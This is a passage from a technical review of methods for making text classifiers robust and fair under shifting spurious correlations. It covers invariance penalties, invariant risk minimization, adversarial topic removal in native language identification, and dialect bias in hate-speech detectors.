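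The next two tests used the review's sentiment, estimated from its star rating, as the attribute. One task was to predict whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which boots, for example, usually lack, and the other was to predict whether readers had found the review helpful. In both training sets, attribute and label matched 30% of the time, so a classifier could be right 70% of the time by predicting the opposite of the sentiment. If they matched 80% of the time in the test data, the same rule would be right only 20% of the time.

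The fourth task was to decide how two sentences are related. In the training data, the second sentence often contains a negation word such as "not" when it contradicts the first, so the attribute was whether such a word was present.

| Task | Attribute | Direction | Matching penalty | Other penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low rating | Artificial word endings | Label causes text | Conditional: swapping endings changed 1.4% of predictions | Marginal: 2.8% at best |
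| Clothing tag | Sentiment | Label causes text | Conditional: more accurate when the link changed | Marginal: more sensitive to swapped adjectives than without a penalty |
| Helpfulness | Sentiment | Text causes label | Marginal: more accurate when the link changed | Conditional: less robust than with the marginal penalty |
| Relation between sentences | Negation words | Label causes text | Conditional: much better on the worst group | Marginal: no improvement |

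Without a penalty, accuracy on both sentiment-linked tasks fell sharply as the link changed. On the helpfulness task, it was below chance when sentiment and label matched 80% of the time. As expected from the worked example, the matching penalty made accuracy more stable but slightly lowered it on data like the training data.

The wrong penalty, or one that was too strong, could make a classifier worse. On the clothing task, Veitch and colleagues replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. This changed the predicted probabilities of a classifier trained with the marginal penalty more than those of one trained with no penalty. In the test with artificial endings, a strong marginal penalty made predictions less sensitive to the endings, but it also made accuracy very low on data like the training data. In the sentence task, too strong a conditional penalty made the classifier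 give the same answer every time.

By this analysis, Li and colleagues' adversaries enforced the wrong condition for star ratings, because a customer's opinion comes before the review.

There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to protected attributes. First, none of the four attributes was a trait of a person, although Veitch and colleagues discuss the connection to fairness. Second, the helpfulness labels were partly artificial. To control how strongly helpfulness was linked to whether a review was positive or negative, Veitch and colleagues required a different number of votes for each kind of review to count as helpful, and changed these thresholds between test sets. The same review could therefore be "helpful" in one test set and "unhelpful" in another.

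### Invariant risk minimization

The penalties above require the attribute of every training example. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead requires training data from two or more sources, called environments, in which the misleading link has different strengths. Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, applied it to online comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not. The method minimizes:

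sum over environments e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (gradient of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Φ is the classifier's score for a comment, and R_e is the average loss in environment e. The multiplier w is fixed at 1 and only defines the penalty. The classifier incurs a penalty if a slightly higher or lower multiplier would reduce the loss in some environment, because the gradient there is not zero.

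For example, suppose that whether a comment mentions Muslims matches the toxicity label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that used only this clue and learned from both environments together would be 85% confident in its predictions, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The gradients are about 0.087 and −0.087. With λ at 10,000, the two penalties add up to about 150, while the two ordinary losses add up to less than 1. The penalty would be zero for a clue that matched the label 75% of the time in both environments, if the classifier was 75% confident in it.

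Adragna and colleagues built environments like these from Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news articles. The attribute was whether a comment was about a particular group, not whether its author belonged to that group. In each environment, half of all comments were toxic and half of all comments were about the group. In the first training environment, 80% of toxic comments and 20% of non-toxic comments were about the group. In the second, the figures were 90% and 10%. The test environment reversed this pattern, with 10% of toxic comments and 90% of non-toxic comments about the group.

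The classifier, a logistic regression on vectors from a fixed encoder, was trained either normally (the baseline) or with IRM. The error-rate gap in the table is the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates between comments about the group and other comments in the test environment.

| Comments about | In-domain accuracy, baseline | In-domain accuracy, IRM | Accuracy after reversal, baseline | Accuracy after reversal, IRM | Error-rate gap, baseline | Error-rate gap, IRM |
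|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslims | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| People with a mental illness or intellectual disability | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 |

For the first three groups, IRM improved both accuracy and fairness after the link reversed. But random guessing would be 50% accurate, and Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier unaffected by the link could reach about 80%. The demographic parity gap, which is the difference in positive prediction rates, also narrowed from 10.3 to 2.4 points for comments about black people, but it widened from 2.3 to 4.3 points for comments about LGBTQ people.

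The accuracies may be too high. Adragna and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and chose the best using the test environment as well as the training environments. A developer who didn't know how the link would change could not choose settings this way.

IRM trains the classifier to rely on clues whose reliability is stable, but it does not remove the attribute from the representation. Training changed only the weights on the fixed encoder's vectors, so a probe could identify the group from those vectors equally well before and after. To check that IRM relied less on the group, Adragna and colleagues added the group as an explicit input. This lowered accuracy on comments about black people after the reversal from 48.2% to 38.8% for the baseline, but only from 58.1% to 56.0% for IRM.

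The stable clue was mostly the length of the comment. Adragna and colleagues repeated the experiment with two simpler representations, the sum of a comment's word vectors and their average. The sum is larger for longer comments, while the average contains little information about length. With the sum, IRM reached 62.3% after the reversal, but with the average it reached only 50.0%, both in-domain and after the reversal. Length was a fairly reliable guide to toxicity in this collection, but it would probably work less well on Twitter, which limits the length of posts. A classifier can therefore be robust to the experimenters' shift and still transfer badly to another website.

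### Newer experiments

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on a real association between gender and profession. The classifier had to predict from a short biography which of two professions a person had, such as physician or nurse. The person's gender was the typical one for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test data. They also introduced errors into 25% of the labels, which made the biographies less reliable for predicting the label and the classifier more likely to rely on gender.

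Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy after the reversal from 43.4% to 78.8%. For physicians and nurses, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 83.6%. The gain averaged 43.9 points for the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 26.9 points for the five with the least similar. The baseline relied less on gender when the rest of the biography made the professions easy to tell apart, much as the Yelp baseline relied little on the reviewer's gender. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%.

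Grunenwald and colleagues also found that classifiers that rely less on a misleading clue do not always predict better. They inserted actors' names into film reviews, so that Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. They tested the classifiers on a mix of original reviews, reviews with the expected name and reviews with the misleading one. The table shows accuracy on this mix, and how much lower accuracy was on reviews with the misleading name than on the original reviews.

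| Training | Accuracy on mixed reviews | Drop caused by a misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 14.6 points |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 4.9 points |

The stronger penalty nearly eliminated the average effect of the names but made the classifier less accurate overall. The drop in the last row is small partly because the effects on positive and negative reviews cancel out. If Grunenwald and colleagues had judged the classifiers only by their sensitivity to the names, they would have chosen the less accurate one.

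The encoder was again fixed, so these results do not test removal either. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, came closer to testing it. They fine-tuned BERT to detect dementia from speech transcripts, and separately trained it to predict the speaker's gender. In the dementia classifier, they then set to zero some of the weights that had changed most during the gender training. Their main tests reversed the link between gender and dementia between the 480 training transcripts and the 150 test transcripts. The method narrowed the gap in false positive rates between women and men, but the classifier became slightly worse at detecting dementia. This is some evidence that deleting gender information can make a classifier fairer on data where the link has changed, though not more accurate.

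A related method subtracts the attribute from the prompt given to a language model. In *When Prompts Interact*, Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-2 fixed and trained a "soft prompt", a series of 100 vectors placed before each text, to perform the task. They then learned which change to the prompt would make the model predict the confound, and applied the opposite change. On Civil Comments with a reversed link, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve (a measure of how well the model ranks positive examples above negative ones) to 0.788, compared with 0.534 for a simpler form of subtraction. When they trained on the opposite link, the scores were closer, at 0.751 and 0.706. Their analysis suggests that the method can work by removal, making the confound harder to detect in the representation, or by leaving the confound there and reducing its influence on the prediction.

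DistilBERT, BERT and GPT-2 are small and old by 2026 standards. Work on newer systems has studied counterfactual invariance in open-ended answers rather than classification. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers to pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. Standard reinforcement learning improved the answers overall but widened the quality gaps between groups. Their training method reduced these gaps while preserving quality. They did not test whether the model then performed better on data with a different group-label link.

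### Shifts that researchers did not build

In all the experiments so far that tested a changed link between group and label, the researchers created the change themselves by selecting examples, inserting words or moving the threshold for a label. They often reversed the link completely, which maximizes any benefit from ignoring the attribute. Whether that benefit matters in practice depends on how much such links change on their own.

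Landeiro and Culotta studied two natural changes in politics. In the first, they predicted the party of Canadian members of parliament from their speeches. The confound was whether the speaker's party was in government, which reversed when the Conservatives replaced the Liberals. They trained on speeches from the old parliament and gradually added examples from the new one. With five new examples, the best approach was to discard most of the old data to balance the groups. After 58, back-door adjustment did better. The baseline and one other method took longest to recover.

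In the second experiment, they predicted the party of members of the US Congress from tweets, with healthcare as the confounding topic. They trained on tweets from late 2013 and tested on tweets from 2014 to 2016. The correlation between topic and party changed by up to 0.4, compared with up to 1.6 in the experiment on Twitter users' cities. Even so, the baseline's F1 fell from 0.785 where the correlation had not changed to 0.64 where it had changed most. Back-door adjustment scored about 8 points higher there. Its growing advantage suggests that the confound explains part of the baseline's fall, but political language also changed in other ways over those years, which may have contributed.

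The confounds in these experiments were topic and government status, not protected attributes, so neither experiment establishes how much links between labels and gender or race change naturally. IRM has weaker support from tests on natural differences. Grunenwald and colleagues cite WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, in which IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. They also cite a 2021 study of the sentence-relation task, in which IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text such as fiction and telephone conversations. IRM did better when the researchers built environments that differed in the strength of a known misleading clue.

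## Native language identification with topic information removed

Most of the classifiers tested under a changed link between group and label kept the attribute in their representations. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, instead trained an encoder against an adversary to remove topic information, then tested the classifier on essays about new subjects and posts from other forums. (Sachin Kumar, the lead author, is not the Kumar of the 2022 work on probes.) The task was native language identification, which means inferring a writer's first language from their English. Topic is a confound here because Swedes, for example, mention Sweden more than other people do, so a classifier can learn to answer "Swedish" whenever it sees the word "Sweden", without learning how Swedes write English.

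Topic is a property of the text, not a protected attribute of the person who wrote it. The sensitive attribute here is the label, since native language is often associated with ethnicity. The case still tests the argument that removal improves transfer to new datasets, because that argument applies to any misleading clue, protected or not. Removing topic information helped slightly on essays and hurt performance on Reddit.

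### The two datasets

The 11,000 training essays came from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, and were written by speakers of eleven languages. Each essay answered one of eight prompts, which were unevenly spread across languages. In *The Power of Character N-grams in Native Language Identification*, Kulmizev, Blankers and colleagues (2017) counted 12 essays on a tourism prompt among the 1,100 by Italian speakers, and 157 among the 1,100 by Spanish speakers. A classifier could therefore learn to associate tourism less with Italian speakers, a pattern that holds only in this collection. When Kulmizev and colleagues left one prompt out of the training data, their classifier's accuracy fell by 3% to 20%, depending on the prompt.

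Kumar and colleagues measured transfer by leaving one prompt out of training and testing on the essays that answered it. They repeated this for all eight prompts and averaged the results.

Their second dataset consisted of Reddit posts by people who had displayed their country on forums about Europe. They trained on about 260,000 posts by speakers of ten native languages and tested on 32,000 posts from the Europe forums and 32,000 from unrelated ones. The native-language labels are based on users' countries, but they are fairly reliable. Goldin, Rabinovich and Wintner (2018), in *Native Language Identification with User Generated Content*, checked them against a thread that invited users to write in their own language, and 479 of 572 users wrote in the expected one.

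### Scoring topics by log-odds

An adversary needs something to predict, and nobody had labeled these texts by topic. Kumar and colleagues computed topics from the words, using a score from Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*. For each word and each native language:

log-odds score = log(odds of the word among that language's writers) − log(odds of the word among all writers)

The odds are the word's count divided by the count of all other words. A small number (the "prior") is added to every count so that a word used by only one group doesn't get an infinite score. Rare words can still score too high. In US Senate speeches about abortion, the odds of a Republican saying "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, compared with 5.4 times for variants of "baby". Monroe and colleagues therefore rank words by the score divided by its standard error.

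On Reddit, the highest-scoring words were mostly places, nationalities and political names, such as "Stockholm" for Swedish and "Syriza" for Greek. The German list included the word "also", which may reflect how Germans write rather than what they write about.

A sigmoid function then squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the odds of "Sweden" are five times the average among Swedes and a quarter of the average among Greeks. The scores are about 1.6 and −1.4, and the sigmoid turns them into 0.83 and 0.20. A word that everyone uses equally gets 0.5. After rescaling these values into probabilities, Kumar and colleagues multiply them over all the words in a text:

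topic share for a language ∝ p(word 1 | language) × p(word 2 | language) × … × p(last word | language)

The result is a set of shares that add up to 1, one for each native language's "topic." A post that mentions Stockholm twice might have a share of 0.9 for the Swedish topic.

These shares amount to a simple prediction of the label from word counts, so a classifier could not be very accurate if its representation contained no information about them. As with Li and colleagues' star ratings, the adversary pushes the representation towards marginal independence, but Veitch and colleagues' analysis implies that conditional independence would have been the better target.

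The usual alternative is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which uses no labels and finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Kumar and colleagues tried it with 50 topics, but expected it to miss some topical information and to pick up some real signs of native language. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (2023), which is about telling translated from original text, uses topics found without labels to put an upper limit on how far topic could account for the labels.

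### Training the encoder and adversaries in turn

With gradient reversal, encoder and adversary change at the same time. Kumar and colleagues trained them alternately:

1. Train the encoder and the language classifier in the ordinary way until they stop improving.
2. Freeze the encoder and train an adversary to predict the topic shares from the representation.
3. Freeze the adversary and train the encoder and classifier to predict the language while making the adversary give every topic an equal share.
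4. Go back to step 2, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

In step 3 the encoder and classifier minimize:

language loss + cross-entropy between equal shares and the adversary's output

With ten topics, the second term is about 4.15 if the adversary gives one topic 91% and the others 1% each, and 2.30, its minimum, if it gives each 10%. Gradient reversal rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong. Unlike the equal-shares target, it therefore rewards a representation that leads the adversary to confidently predict "Greek" for every Swedish text, even though that representation still identifies the Swedish texts.

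At first this failed. After each round of step 3 the adversary gave every topic an equal share, but when Kumar and colleagues trained it again, it recovered the topics accurately. The encoder had only moved the information into a different form. For example, if the topic is in the first number of the representation, the encoder can make the adversary fail by moving it to the second, then move it back once the adversary has learned to use the second. This is also how a fresh probe could succeed where Elazar and Goldberg's adversary had failed.

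The remedy was to keep a pool of adversaries. Each round trains a new adversary from scratch and adds it to the pool, and each update in step 3 uses one drawn at random. Moving the topic information back to the first number no longer hides it, because the pool still contains the adversary that learned to find it there.

Elazar and Goldberg had also tried restarting their adversary at intervals. When they ran several adversaries at once, these differed only in their random starting points. The adversaries in the 2019 pool come from different stages of training, and only one is used at a time. Later, Han and colleagues ran several adversaries together but trained them to rely on different features, which reduced bias more than standard adversarial training did and made training more stable.

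### Results against the baseline

The table gives accuracy for the baseline, three versions of removal, and a simple classifier that uses only style: function words (such as "the" and "of"), sequences of parts of speech, and sentence length.

| Method | Essays, in-domain | Essays, unseen prompt | Reddit, Europe forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
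| Alternating training, log-odds topics | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |
| Alternating training, LDA topics | 59.1% | 50.1% | 46.2% | 21.9% |
| Gradient reversal, log-odds topics | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
| Style features only | 55.3% | 50.9% | 21.2% | 18.5% |
| *Random guessing* | 9.1% | 9.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

On the essays, removing log-odds topics barely lowered in-domain accuracy and raised accuracy on unseen prompts by 2.1 points. On Reddit, it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on the Europe forums and by 2.8 points on the other forums.

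The abstract's claim that the model "generalizes better" therefore depends on the essay results. On both Reddit test sets, the classifier with no topic removal beats the proposed method. This is easy to miss because the paper reports that baseline early, to motivate the method, and gives the removal results in a later table. There the proposed method comes first on both test sets, but it is compared only with other ways of removing topic.

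The gain on the essays is also small given how few essays there were. Kumar and colleagues write that they had 1,100 development essays per language, but *A Report on the 2017 Native Language Identification Shared Task* (Malmasi, Evanini and colleagues, 2017), which describes how the data were assembled, gives 1,100 in total. With that total, a gain of 2.1 points is about 23 essays. If exactly one of the two classifiers was right on a fifth of the essays, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.6 points either way, so chance could explain the gain. The Reddit loss is harder to attribute to a small sample, because each test set had 32,000 posts.

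Both essay classifiers were also weak. The 2017 competition organizers' baseline, a linear classifier using word counts, scored 71.1% on that year's test essays, and the best entry scored 88.2%. A model with that much room for improvement might improve for reasons unrelated to topic. The LDA version is a partial control for this because it used the same alternating training to hide different topics. Its accuracy on unseen prompts was 8.2 points below the baseline's, so alternating training does not always improve accuracy.

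Gradient reversal did far worse, falling almost to chance on the essays. Kumar and colleagues found it unstable and sensitive to its settings, and they suggest that it suits attributes with a few categories, such as binary gender, better than a set of continuous shares. They report one value of λ, 0.2, which is 200 times the weight that Li and colleagues used, so a smaller value might have avoided the drop. The results depended on the method, so testing only gradient reversal would have suggested that removing topic ruins the classifier, and testing only LDA topics would have suggested that it makes transfer worse on both datasets.

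### Masking country names

Kumar and colleagues tested what the classifiers relied on without retraining them. In the Reddit test posts, they replaced the words most strongly linked to a native language with a blank token.

| Top words masked | Europe forums, baseline | Europe forums, removal | Other forums, baseline | Other forums, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 48.8% | 25.7% | 22.9% |
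| 20 | 32.8% | 38.7% | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 31.6% | 36.2% | 20.4% | 21.5% |
| 100 | 30.1% | 33.5% | 19.7% | 21.2% |
| 200 | 28.5% | 31.9% | 18.7% | 20.4% |

With the top 20 words masked, the baseline lost 19.7 points on the Europe forums, while the classifier with topic information removed lost 10.1. Removal therefore made the classifier less dependent on country names, but it still relied on them somewhat. On the other forums, it outperformed the baseline only when the names were masked.

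Kumar and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on posts with the top 20 words already masked, and this much simpler method did as well as adversarial training. On masked test posts, it scored 38.7% on the Europe forums and 21.9% on the others, while the classifier trained with adversaries scored 38.7% and 21.6%. Adversarial training apparently taught the encoder no more about style than masking the words did.

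They also listed the words to which each classifier gave the highest attention weights, which the encoder uses to combine the words of a post. The baseline's top words were all names of countries, nationalities and languages, while those of the classifier with removal were nearly all function words, such as "the", "in", "to" and "of". This is plausible because learners find prepositions and articles hard. More recently, Utami and Sasano (2026) found in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* that Japanese, Chinese and Korean authors used fewer articles than others in research abstracts published up to 2015, as expected, since their languages have no articles.

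Because researchers dispute whether attention weights show what drives a prediction, Kumar and colleagues also measured the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each word. Function words still ranked highest by this measure, but "Greece", "Romania", "France" and "Finland" were also near the top. Kumar and colleagues do not report whether a newly trained probe could recover the topic shares from the final representation.

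### Why ignoring country names did not help elsewhere

In the earlier example with women's and men's reviews, the gender clue became harmful when its link to the label reversed. By contrast, although fewer posts mention Sweden on a Reddit forum about cooking or games, those that do are probably still more likely to be by Swedes. A country name is therefore useful in fewer posts, but its absence from the others does no harm.

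Suppose 40% of posts on the Europe forums and 10% on other forums name the author's country. Suppose also that a classifier that uses these names is right about 90% of the posts containing them, and that style alone gives the right answer 20% of the time. This classifier scores 48% on the Europe forums and 27% elsewhere. The drop shows heavy reliance on names and could be mistaken for a failure to generalize, but the classifier still does better on both than one that ignores names, which scores 20% everywhere. Even if removing names led a classifier to learn style better and raised its accuracy to 25%, it would still score lower on the other forums than the one that uses names.

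The baseline's results fit this account. Masking the top 20 words lowered its accuracy on the other forums by 4.7 points, so the names were helping there, though some of the loss may come from the blank tokens, which were not in its training data. Names do sometimes mislead the classifier. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline labeled a Swedish author's post about Polish history as Polish, while the classifier with removal labeled it correctly. Such posts were evidently too few to outweigh the posts where names helped.

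Goldin and colleagues saw the same pattern in the same collection with 23 languages, where guessing would be right 4.35% of the time. Accuracy with content features fell from 70.3% on the Europe forums to 36.0% on others. Accuracy with style features fell less, from 22.4% to 14.9%, but was still less than half that of content features on the other forums. In *BigNLI*, Kramp, Cassani and Emmery (2024) instead trained a classifier on forums unrelated to Europe. Its accuracy rose from 65.4% on those forums to 85.5% on the Europe forums, where country names are more common.

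The essays were better suited to topic removal than the Reddit posts. The link between "tourist" and native language came from who had answered which prompt, so it could mislead a classifier on a new prompt. Learners also make more mistakes than the fluent writers on Reddit, so their writing has more clues to native language after topic information is removed. The style-only classifier reached 50.9% on unseen prompts, compared with 18.5% on other Reddit forums.

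Datasets also differ in more than topic. Kramp and colleagues tested five languages that appear in both collections. A classifier trained on the forums unrelated to Europe scored 82.1% on those forums but 37.0% on TOEFL essays. The essays are much shorter and their writers are less fluent, and hiding country names would not remove either difference.

### Names and stereotypes in newer models

Later work with a large language model found evidence of native language in the essays that the 2019 classifiers had missed. In *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) masked places, nationalities, personal names and non-English words, then used Llama 3.1 70B to compute how probable each essay was if its author spoke each candidate language. They chose the language that made the essay most probable, which was right 96.0% of the time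 for nine of the eleven languages, with no training on learners' essays. The model may have seen these essays before, but the method also reached 92.0% on a collection that was not public when the model was released.

Native language remains harder to identify in fluent writing. Utami and Sasano fine-tuned a language model to classify research abstracts by eight language backgrounds. Its accuracy was 72.8% on papers up to 2015 but 63.3% on papers from 2023 to 2025, perhaps because writing tools are making authors' English more alike.

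Newer models also use names, even when instructed not to. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (Uluslu, Kew and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B identified four native languages from TOEFL essays with an F1 of 96.5. When the researchers added a signature with a name and address from the wrong country, F1 fell to 24.6, although they had told the model to ignore such information. Blanking out names and places hardly changed F1 on the original essays (96.4) and kept it at 95.6 on essays with false signatures. It did not protect against a false stereotype, such as a remark about drinking espresso standing at the bar, which cut F1 to 28.3.

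Their more robust method used separate prompts to extract evidence about grammar, vocabulary and other features, then a final prompt to choose the native language. Its F1 was 73.7 on the original essays, 22.8 points lower than asking the model directly, and barely fell, to 73.1, with the false stereotype. As on Reddit, the method that ignored background clues did better only on texts where those clues had been made useless or false.

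## Hate speech and toxicity detectors moved to new datasets

Hate speech and abuse classifiers often flag harmless posts, including posts in African American English (AAE) and posts that only mention a group, such as "I am a Muslim". AAE is also the dialect in which Li and colleagues found their largest tagging gains. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes that result and a similar one for classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a popular toxicity model and found that it scored AAE text as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in Standard American English.

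Biased labels are part of the problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites evidence that annotators who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs are more likely to rate AAE as toxic. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that annotators stop marking such tweets as abusive once they know the author's dialect and race. A classifier trained on the original labels learns the annotators' mistakes, and repeating those mistakes raises its score on a test set labeled the same way. Accuracy on a new dataset is therefore an unreliable measure of improvement here, so researchers also count how many harmless posts a classifier flags.

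Adragna and colleagues tested toxicity classifiers by selecting comments so that the link between group and label reversed. In most of the experiments below, the new texts come from a different collection, so the link differs without deliberate selection.

### Hiding dialect with an adversary

Xia and colleagues used three collections of tweets. The first, which Davidson and colleagues released in 2017, has about 25,000 tweets that annotators labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, which Founta and colleagues released in 2018, has about 100,000 labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Neither collection recorded the writers' dialects, so Xia and colleagues used an existing dialect model and counted a tweet as African American English (AAE) if the model gave that dialect a probability of at least 80%. The third collection was a sample of 20,000 tweets associated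 with African American users. It had no abuse labels, so they treated every tweet in it as harmless, since abuse is rare in ordinary tweets.

Their encoder was a small LSTM. They trained it in alternation with an adversary, as Kumar, Wintner and colleagues had done to hide topics. In the second stage, the encoder and the abuse classifier minimized:

0.05 × abuse loss + 0.95 × loss for making the adversary 50% confident in each dialect

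The classifier became inaccurate even on its training data when the abuse loss had a weight near zero, and it overfitted when the weight was large.

The table shows each classifier's false positive rate, which is the percentage of harmless AAE tweets it flagged. The second and fourth rows test transfer to a new dataset, but only for false positives on AAE tweets.

| Training tweets | Test tweets | Flagged as offensive, no removal | Flagged as offensive, removal | Flagged as hate, no removal | Flagged as hate, removal |
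|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta, held back | 20.9% | 17.7% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Founta | Third collection | 16.4% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson | Davidson, held back | 38.3% | 42.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Davidson | Third collection | 23.7% | 24.3% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

When the classifier was trained on the Founta tweets, removal helped on both test sets. In the third collection, it flagged about 430 fewer tweets as offensive and about 100 fewer as hate speech. Accuracy on held-back Founta tweets fell slightly, from 81.2% to 80.3%, while F1 averaged over the categories rose slightly, from 66.2 to 66.8. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect annotation errors, since correctly accepting a harmless AAE tweet counts as a mistake if the annotators marked it as abusive.

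With the Davidson tweets, removal raised the false positive rate on AAE tweets from 38.3% to 42.6%. This is a difference of about two tweets, because the test set had only 49 harmless AAE tweets. Annotators had marked 97% of its AAE tweets as toxic, compared with 71% in the Founta test set. Xia and colleagues conclude that the Davidson test set is too small to judge the method. But the same classifier also did slightly worse on the 20,000 tweets in the third collection, which a small test set can't explain. A more likely reason is that the training data also contained very few harmless AAE tweets for the classifier to learn from.

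The successful result also calls for caution because Xia and colleagues report false positives only for AAE. The classifier may have learned to flag fewer tweets overall instead of treating the dialects more equally. The dialect model and the third collection also come from the same earlier research, so the adversary and the test share one definition of AAE.

Removal was also incomplete, since the adversary's accuracy at identifying AAE fell by only 2 to 10 points, depending on the dataset. With further training, the abuse classifier's accuracy dropped sharply. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, also reduced racial bias on tweets from a new collection, but by reweighting the training tweets rather than by removal.

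### Removing dialect once and reusing the encoder

Removing dialect separately for every dataset is expensive, and many datasets have no information about dialect. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Mitigating Classification Bias via Transfer Learning*, tested whether developers could do it once and reuse the result:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a first dataset while removing the attribute.
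2. Keep the encoder and discard the final layer.
3. Fine-tune the encoder and a new final layer on a second dataset, without removal and without attribute labels.

This setup tests encoder transfer. It also tests fairness transfer, by checking whether the second classifier still flags fewer harmless posts. The most useful comparison is with "plain transfer", which follows the same steps without removal, so any difference comes from the removal. If the comparison is instead with a classifier trained directly on the second dataset, a difference could come from the additional training data.

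For dialect, the first dataset was the Founta tweets and the second was the Davidson tweets. Jin and colleagues used gradient reversal, giving the adversary's loss the same weight as the classification loss. As an alternative, they penalized the classifier for relying on 50 words associated with both AAE and the abuse labels. They measured accuracy on held-out Davidson tweets and on 20,000 AAE tweets sampled from the same source as Xia and colleagues' third collection. They checked some of the AAE tweets by hand and judged 93% of those clearly non-toxic.

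Jin and colleagues published a revised version in 2021, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, with different results for the adversary. The table includes both sets of results. The last column shows the percentage of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier correctly accepted.

| Training before the Davidson tweets | Accuracy on Davidson tweets | Harmless AAE tweets accepted |
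|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| None, but with an adversary on the Davidson tweets | 91.1% | 77.5% |
| Founta, no removal | 91.3% | 79.0% |
| Founta, adversary (2020 version) | 91.6% | 80.0% |
| Founta, adversary (2021 version) | 91.2% | 81.2% |
| Founta, word penalty (2020 version) | 91.4% | 80.3% |
| Founta and Gab, no removal | 91.6% | 81.0% |
| Founta and Stormfront, no removal | 91.6% | 81.1% |

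In the 2021 figures, the classifier accepted 81.2% of the harmless AAE tweets, compared with 78.8% after direct training, and its accuracy on the Davidson tweets was almost unchanged (91.2% against 91.5%). This is a modest success for fairness transfer, but not evidence that removal makes the classifier more accurate on a new dataset. Removal on the Founta tweets also did better than removal on the Davidson tweets, which fits the explanation that the Davidson data have too few harmless AAE examples.

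It is less clear how much of the improvement came from removal. Plain transfer reached 79.0%, so the adversary added 2.2 points by the 2021 figures but 1.0 by the 2020 figures. In the 2020 version, results with the adversary had a standard deviation of 1.7 points over three runs, so a one-point gain could easily be due to chance.

The last two rows of the table raise a more serious doubt, because more varied training data seems to have worked as well as hiding dialect, and hiding dialect added nothing to it. In these runs, Jin and colleagues added training data from a second source, either Gab or Stormfront, and used no removal. The classifiers accepted 81.0% and 81.1% of harmless AAE tweets, about the same as the best result with removal. With a dialect adversary and a word penalty for group mentions added, both figures were 81.1%.

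Jin and colleagues also split the Founta tweets in half, removed dialect information while training on one half, and fine-tuned on the other. Transfer should have been easier here because the two halves have the same kinds of tweets and labels. But the classifier labeled only 71.1% of the harmless AAE tweets as harmless, compared with 70.4% for plain transfer and 73.6% for training directly on the second half.

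The results were better when the first stage also included half of the Gab or Stormfront data. With a dialect adversary and a word penalty for group mentions, the classifier accepted 76.6% in both cases, compared with 73.0% and 71.1% for plain transfer. The adversary was probably responsible, since using a word penalty for dialect instead gave 73.1% and 72.2%. This is the paper's clearest evidence that an adversary's effect can survive fine-tuning. It is hard to explain why the effect appears only when the first stage includes another dataset, and why the same combinations added nothing on the Davidson tweets. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning on data where nearly every AAE tweet is labeled toxic teaches the classifier to link the dialect with toxicity again.

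### Group mentions and the penalty on listed words

In the other half of the study, which was about harmless mentions of groups, Jin and colleagues transferred encoders between posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. According to the 2021 version, adversarial removal failed for group mentions. This is perhaps unsurprising, because hate speech usually attacks a group, and an encoder that hid every mention of a group would discard much of what the classifier needs.

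The results for group mentions therefore come from the word penalty. During training, the method removes a listed word from a post and measures how much the prediction changes. It then minimizes:

classification loss + α × sum of squared changes for the listed words

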